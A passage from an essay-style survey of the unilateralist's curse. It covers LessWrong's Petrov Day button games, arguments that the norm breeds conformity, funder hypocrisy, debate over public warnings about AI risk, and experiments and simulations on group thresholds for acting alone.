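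Ruby was somewhat reassured that 335 users with scores above 300 had visited the site that day and apparently none had pressed the button, even though they could have done so anonymously. But Ruby admitted that a high-scoring user who wanted to stay hidden had good reason to wait until the threshold was low.

LessWrong's *Petrov Day* page lists two more events on the site. In 2023 users voted on the day's most important virtue, and some were offered a link that would overrule the vote. The first person to click it ended up designing the next year's game. In *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective*, Arnold (2024) describes wanting that game to offer an interesting choice instead of a performance. More than 300 users opted in. Ten played generals on two opposing sides, each able to launch alone, and two played Petrov and could earn rewards for accurate reports.

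Nobody launched, but there was a near miss. Early in the day one of the Petrovs told a moderator to report incoming missiles if the count passed a certain level, a policy with about a 40% chance of causing a false alarm. The site had crashed at the time, and the organisers had already decided to skip that round without knowing about the message. People still hold the ceremonies, and *A new version of the Petrov Day booklet* (2026) offers an updated script for a gathering of 60 to 80 minutes.

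### Whether Petrov was a unilateralist

Some users doubted that the button had much to do with the curse, because taking down a useful website seemed purely harmful and gave well-meaning people little to disagree about. One commenter on the 2019 follow-up suggested attaching a $10,000 donation to the button and keeping the presser's name secret, to create a real dilemma. A member of the LessWrong team replied that many code holders had surely been tempted, and that in a large enough group somebody would decide the joke was worth it. The offer to trade a code for a malaria donation supports this reply. Still, the organisers had promised to name anyone who launched, so the early results may show only that people avoid public embarrassment.

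A deeper objection was that the exercise honoured Petrov, who trusted his own judgment against procedure at some risk to himself, but rewarded people for doing what the organisers asked. One commenter on the 2021 retrospective thought the exercise showed only that community members fall in line under social pressure. *How would you run the Petrov Day game* argues that the false message of 2020 came closer to Petrov's situation, since he too had to decide whether to believe an alarming signal.

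One of the organisers' several answers was that Petrov acted alone with respect to the Soviet chain of command but not with respect to humanity, since most people would have wanted him to do what he did. Bostrom and colleagues had similarly counted the views of a wider group in discussing Daniel Ellsberg, and their argument had the same weakness. Ruby conceded that using one's own judgment and not acting alone are "in some tension", and proposed reconciling them with a rule that people should rely on their own judgment to avoid destructive actions, but never on their judgment alone to take them.

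Ruby's rule works well in Petrov's case, because passing on the alarm was clearly the more dangerous choice. It helps less when people can't tell which choice is destructive. Leong, for example, believed that entering his code would save the site. The horsepox team could argue that the greater danger was not having a safer vaccine, while its critics could argue that it was more people knowing how to make a poxvirus.

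In 2019, a user complained that the holiday honoured what it claimed to oppose. Pace replied that the key problem with attempts to lift the curse might be that "it's very easy to enforce dangerous conformity". People punished for acting alone may never speak up again, and others who feel held back may stop caring whether their actions harm the community. He had the impression that most people lean towards conformity, but that a small number of unilateralists had done an outsized share of the harm. He was tentative about this, because failures caused by conformity often go unnoticed.

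## Complaints that the norm was overused, and experiments on how people decide (2020 to the present)

Pace, who wanted the norm to succeed, had worried that attempts to lift the curse would enforce conformity. From 2020 on, others argued that the norm was already doing more harm than the curse.

### Whether people already conform too much

Bostrom and colleagues conceded that the curse might once have usefully offset other pressures against acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that those pressures are as strong as ever. People go along with the group, as Solomon Asch's conformity experiments showed, and they are loyal to their friends. Institutions punish dissenters, sometimes with prison but more often by withholding money and promotion. Finding a better way to do anything is also already hard. The post therefore treats the principle of conformity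 as another obstacle to progress.

On this view, acting alone does far more good than harm in most areas. Where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the dangers, and well-meaning altruists cause little of the harm. Anyone who wants to stop a project should therefore name the specific harm they expect from it. This demand is fair for most projects, and it would rule out objections based only on the vague lack of enthusiasm that 80,000 Hours warns founders about. It doesn't work for information hazards, because an objector may be unable to describe the harm without spreading the dangerous information.

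The post's examples of people who did good by acting alone include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. One commenter replied that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the same common good. Galileo and the Church had different values, and many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. The same objection applies to Schindler and Tubman, who defied people bent on murder and slavery. Semmelweis is a better example, since his colleagues also wanted their patients to live. The commenter thought the curse was a more serious problem for effective altruists than for most groups in history, because they had come together around similar ideas of the good. If so, the historical record offers little guidance on how a movement like EA should behave.

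Other commenters argued about technology. One said that the inventor of the machine gun changed little, because somebody else would soon have invented it, whereas a new invention might now end human history or make it much safer. Another pointed to a series of technologies with increasingly global and permanent effects, from fossil fuels to nuclear weapons and microplastics. A sceptic answered that people in every age could have said the same, about gunpowder or even new trade routes, and that committees have a poor record too. They also suggested that society tends to restrain inventors once a danger becomes clear, so caution should come after the invention.

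That works only if the first mistake is survivable. Armstrong says restraint came too late for leaded petrol because governments in the 1920s had no effective way to catch pollution. He adds that rare disasters are hard to judge in advance, since there is little data about them and people's estimates vary more. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* is persuasive about ordinary projects, where somebody can usually repair the damage, but much less so about the cases Bostrom and colleagues mainly had in mind.

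### Vetoes and borrowed opinions

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, LessWrong users argued over a post that questioned the credibility of the CDC, the American public health agency. One critic thought it reckless to undermine the only institution able to respond to the epidemic. Another user suspected that people sometimes invoked the curse to protect an interest group's power, and reread the original paper to see whether it supported this use. The user concluded from the paper's spoiler case that a reviewer who blocks a post that every other reviewer thinks is fine is also acting unilaterally.

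The user also doubted that more variety was bad. If people publish criticism of institutions on their own judgment, there will be more of both good and bad criticism, which may be an excellent trade. The curse matters more than the corresponding blessing only if the worst results do more harm than the best do good. The critic accepted this for criticism in general but not for an attack on a health agency as an epidemic took off, and noted that LessWrong posts sometimes reach a wide public. The two disagreed about how much harm one post could do, which the unilateralist's curse doesn't determine.

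Instead of vetoes, the user suggested relying on the site's voting system. Anyone could post, and readers would vote down whatever most of them thought harmful. Others objected that downvotes can't undo the publication of someone's home address, and that experts may recognise a danger that most voters miss. For posts of that kind, a small panel could read drafts and decide by majority, so that no one person could publish or block a post alone.

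Wording is part of the problem. *Framing issues with the unilateralist's curse* (Zhang, 2020) had discussed framing on the EA Forum in January 2020. Bostrom and colleagues use one name for both wrongful acting and wrongful blocking, but "unilateralist" suggests only the person who acts, so the term is easier to use against a founder than against an objector.

A majority can mislead if its members get their opinions from the same source. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90% of people follow one guru. Whatever the guru favours would look like a collective decision, and anyone who disagrees would look like a unilateralist, even if the other 10% follow many different gurus and all agree that this one is wrong.

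Suppose each independent adviser is right 70% of the time. Nine people who repeat one guru's objection count as one opinion, which puts the odds at 7 to 3 against a project. Three independent supporters put the odds at (7/3)^3, or nearly 13 to 1, in favour. Combining the two gives odds of about 5 to 1 in favour, even though the vote is nine to three against.

The commenter argued that people worried about the curse may discourage disagreement, which produces the independent opinions that make a group's judgment valuable. The proposed solution was "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to the paper's slogan about complying in action and defying in thought. This is good advice but hard to follow in a small movement, where people who disagree openly may depend on the same few employers and funders as everyone else.

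### Ordinary members and large funders

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and longtime contributor to the EA Forum, complained that the movement's leaders used the norm hypocritically. He said that ordinary members who wanted to try something risky had to beware of the curse and build consensus, while Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, could give $30 million to OpenAI or support economic policies whose effects it didn't understand well, and call this good judgment.

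One reply was that the curse doesn't apply to a funder with no peers. If a thousand thoughtful people each have a button that would wipe out all mosquitoes, and nobody has pressed it, each should take the others' restraint as a warning. Someone with the only button has no such evidence and should just judge whether pressing it would do good. When Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant, its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, may have been the only billionaire who approached giving the way the movement did. By contrast, many people could start an aggressive AI protest group, so anyone considering it should ask why nobody has.

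The reply is right about the mathematics, but it assumes that only effective altruists count as peers. Other wealthy people could have funded OpenAI, and some did. Even a funder that acts alone has reason to consult others, because it can be wrong and outsiders may know something it doesn't. If being the only one able to act exempts a person from the norm, the norm weakens as power becomes more concentrated, which is close to Sempere's complaint. Even if the rule is consistent, it may leave the movement's most consequential decisions with the least outside scrutiny.

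Another critic thought Sempere wanted leaders to pursue their goals with fewer constraints, which seemed unwise after the collapse of FTX. Sempere answered that he wanted the movement to be more ambitious and to use numbers more, but did not think more was always better. He also thought members whose priorities differed from the leadership's should be slower to follow it. He was therefore asking for more freedom for ordinary members at least as much as for tighter limits on funders.

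### Public warnings about AI

Before 2023, Aaron Scher used public alarm about AI as an example in a guide to the curse. He pointed out that almost anyone can shout that AI will kill everybody, and that others in the movement had considered it but mostly decided against it because it made them look strange and didn't clearly help make AI safe. Scher added that he wasn't saying nobody should ever do it.

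Public interest grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In the week after an open letter called for pausing AI development, a YouGov poll found that 58–61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording, and a replication found 51%. *Go Mobilize* (2023) dates the first public protests against catastrophic risks from AI to that year. By 2026, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of AI, up from a handful in early 2023.

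*Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) asked why nobody had spent the previous decade preparing materials for the press and politicians. One commenter, who organised volunteers to build educational websites, replied that thinkers in AI alignment had little faith in public debate and had sometimes discouraged outreach. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that began informing the public about extinction risks in 2021, recalled that parts of the field had been hostile to the idea. Many junior people were still keen on it. The group placed its first articles in leading Dutch newspapers after about six months.

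These accounts show that people discouraged public warnings, but not that they did so because of the unilateralist's curse. The Observatory's founder thought that effective altruists were reluctant to hold back dangerous technology mostly because they wanted the future it promised. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, made a similar accusation in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (Elmore, 2025), where she wrote that effective altruists saw themselves as a technocratic elite and didn't want to stop technology's momentum. In 2023 she had described a fear closer to the norm. Many people had told her that anything done in the name of AI safety would reflect on everyone in the field and could alienate AI companies or officials in Washington.

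Others in the 2023 discussion thought there had been little to gain from speaking earlier, because the field was tiny, few of its researchers had any talent for persuasion, and the public cared far more about the economy and health care. One researcher had expected the subject to become mainstream eventually, and had chosen to advise a few important decision-makers because he saw no good way to improve the public debate. These reasons might explain why a particular person stayed silent, but they aren't evidence that a warning would do harm. A would-be campaigner who counted such people as objectors would have been too cautious. Their silence was also weak evidence about what to do after ChatGPT, when the audience had changed.

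A better reason for caution was the fear of setting off a race to build superintelligent AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (spring 2026) gives this fear as part of the reason the field had kept quiet. The fear was reasonable, because warnings about superintelligent AI had already spread widely through the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* by Bostrom, who also co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse. The book was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI, so it may have sped up the development it warned about.

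The commentator Anton Leicht still argues against building a popular movement. According to Transformer, he worries that a badly run one would lose the field its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's general support for regulation. Popular demands, such as a halt to new data centres, might also draw attention away from the risk of extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever has organised supporters will shape the result. Consulting experienced campaigners could reduce the risk of bad execution that worries Leicht. McCoy's reply concerns the downside of waiting, which the basic model omits because it treats doing nothing as a fixed baseline.

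Violence has made the dispute more bitter. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack. People can't choose who hears their warnings or take them back, which is a reason to word them carefully. Transformer draws almost the opposite lesson, that frightened people need an organised political movement to join. It observes that decades of climate activism haven't led to the violence one might have expected.

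Nate Soares has become one of the leading advocates of speaking out, though the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he is president, long regarded mass persuasion as a distraction. In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that people who fear extinction often talk to politicians about milder dangers, and that stating the real fear without embarrassment works better. He had given similar advice about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He recalls thinking that building the bill explicitly around extinction would make it less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation, though he admits that this memory could be hindsight.

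One skeptical commenter, who put the risk of disaster at about 25%, thought that a coalition united only by the word "stop" could make matters much worse, and compared it to the Iranian leftists who helped to bring down the Shah without knowing what would follow. Another thought that politicians in Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. If that is right, earlier warnings would have achieved little, and the years of silence did less harm than critics of that silence suppose. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) adds that people respond poorly to talk of extinction, partly because they avoid thinking about death and partly because the danger is unconnected to their own experience. But this is a reason to choose a different message, and Soares's critics were mostly arguing about what to say rather than whether to speak.

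### How people decide in experiments

All these complaints assume that people are already cautious enough, or too cautious, about acting alone. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplemental studies with another 847. (The first author, Joshua Lewis of New York University, is not the Lewis who wrote about horsepox.) Some experiments gave professional scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, while others were economic games with members of the public. In every case, people who could impose an outcome on the group shared a goal but had different information about whether the outcome would serve it.

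Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often imposed an outcome that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad result, so they sometimes held back when acting looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. Fear of responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

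Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation from 2025, rebuilds one of the games from the original study. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player gets a private clue that points to one of the boxes and has a stated chance, from 51% to 100%, of being right. The group opens A unless at least one player chooses B. Players decide beforehand how strong a clue for B must be for them to act on it.

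A lone player should follow any clue. In a group, as with the scientists and their HIV paper, the others' silence is evidence against acting. If clues are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the best threshold t for all n players to use satisfies

t / (1 − t) = ((2 − t) / t)^(n − 1).

The left side is the odds for B given a clue exactly at the threshold. The right side is the odds for A given that the other n − 1 players stayed silent. The best threshold is 67% for two players and rises steeply as the group grows.

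Real players barely adjusted their thresholds to the size of the group. In Baldava's approximation of the original data, the average threshold was about 76% when the prize was one cent, and it rose by about one percentage point between groups of three and groups of fifty. The table shows what would happen if everyone used a threshold of 76%.

| Players | Best threshold | Chance of wrongly opening B when the prize is in A, if all use 76% | Chance of finding the prize, if all use 76% | Chance of finding the prize, if all use the best threshold |
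|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 16% | 82% | 82% |
| 10 | 89% | 45% | 77% | 89% |
| 50 | 97% | 95% | 53% | 96% |

Three players do about as well as they can, while fifty do little better than a coin toss. Large groups of real people would tend to open B even more often, since thresholds vary and the least cautious player has the most influence. A larger prize made players more careful, raising the average threshold to about 80% when the prize was a dollar, even though the best threshold doesn't depend on the prize. Players largely ignored the number of other players, which should have affected their thresholds a great deal. With three players and a dollar at stake, they were on average slightly too cautious.

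Earlier research on juries was more encouraging. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites a 2000 experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues on unanimous verdicts, in which one juror's vote to acquit matters only if all the others vote to convict. Individual jurors seemed to take this into account, although the theory predicted group verdicts less well. The reasoning may be easier in a jury, where everyone knows how many others are voting and what effect each vote has.

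Most of the complaints in this debate concern a community that already teaches people about the curse, whereas Lewis and colleagues chose their professional samples by occupation. Their results are a good reason to explain the curse to people who haven't heard of it, particularly when many of them could take the same step, but weaker evidence that effective altruists still act alone too often. Players in the box game decide privately, but effective altruists who act alone risk their reputations, friendships and funding, which probably strengthens the fear of responsibility. That could help explain why, according to critics, the movement gave the public too few warnings about AI, even though anyone in it could have given one.

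The same game could test whether effective altruists overuse the norm. Those who understand the argument should set a threshold near 74% in a group of three and near 97% in a group of fifty, while those who have only learned to fear acting alone will set high thresholds in both.
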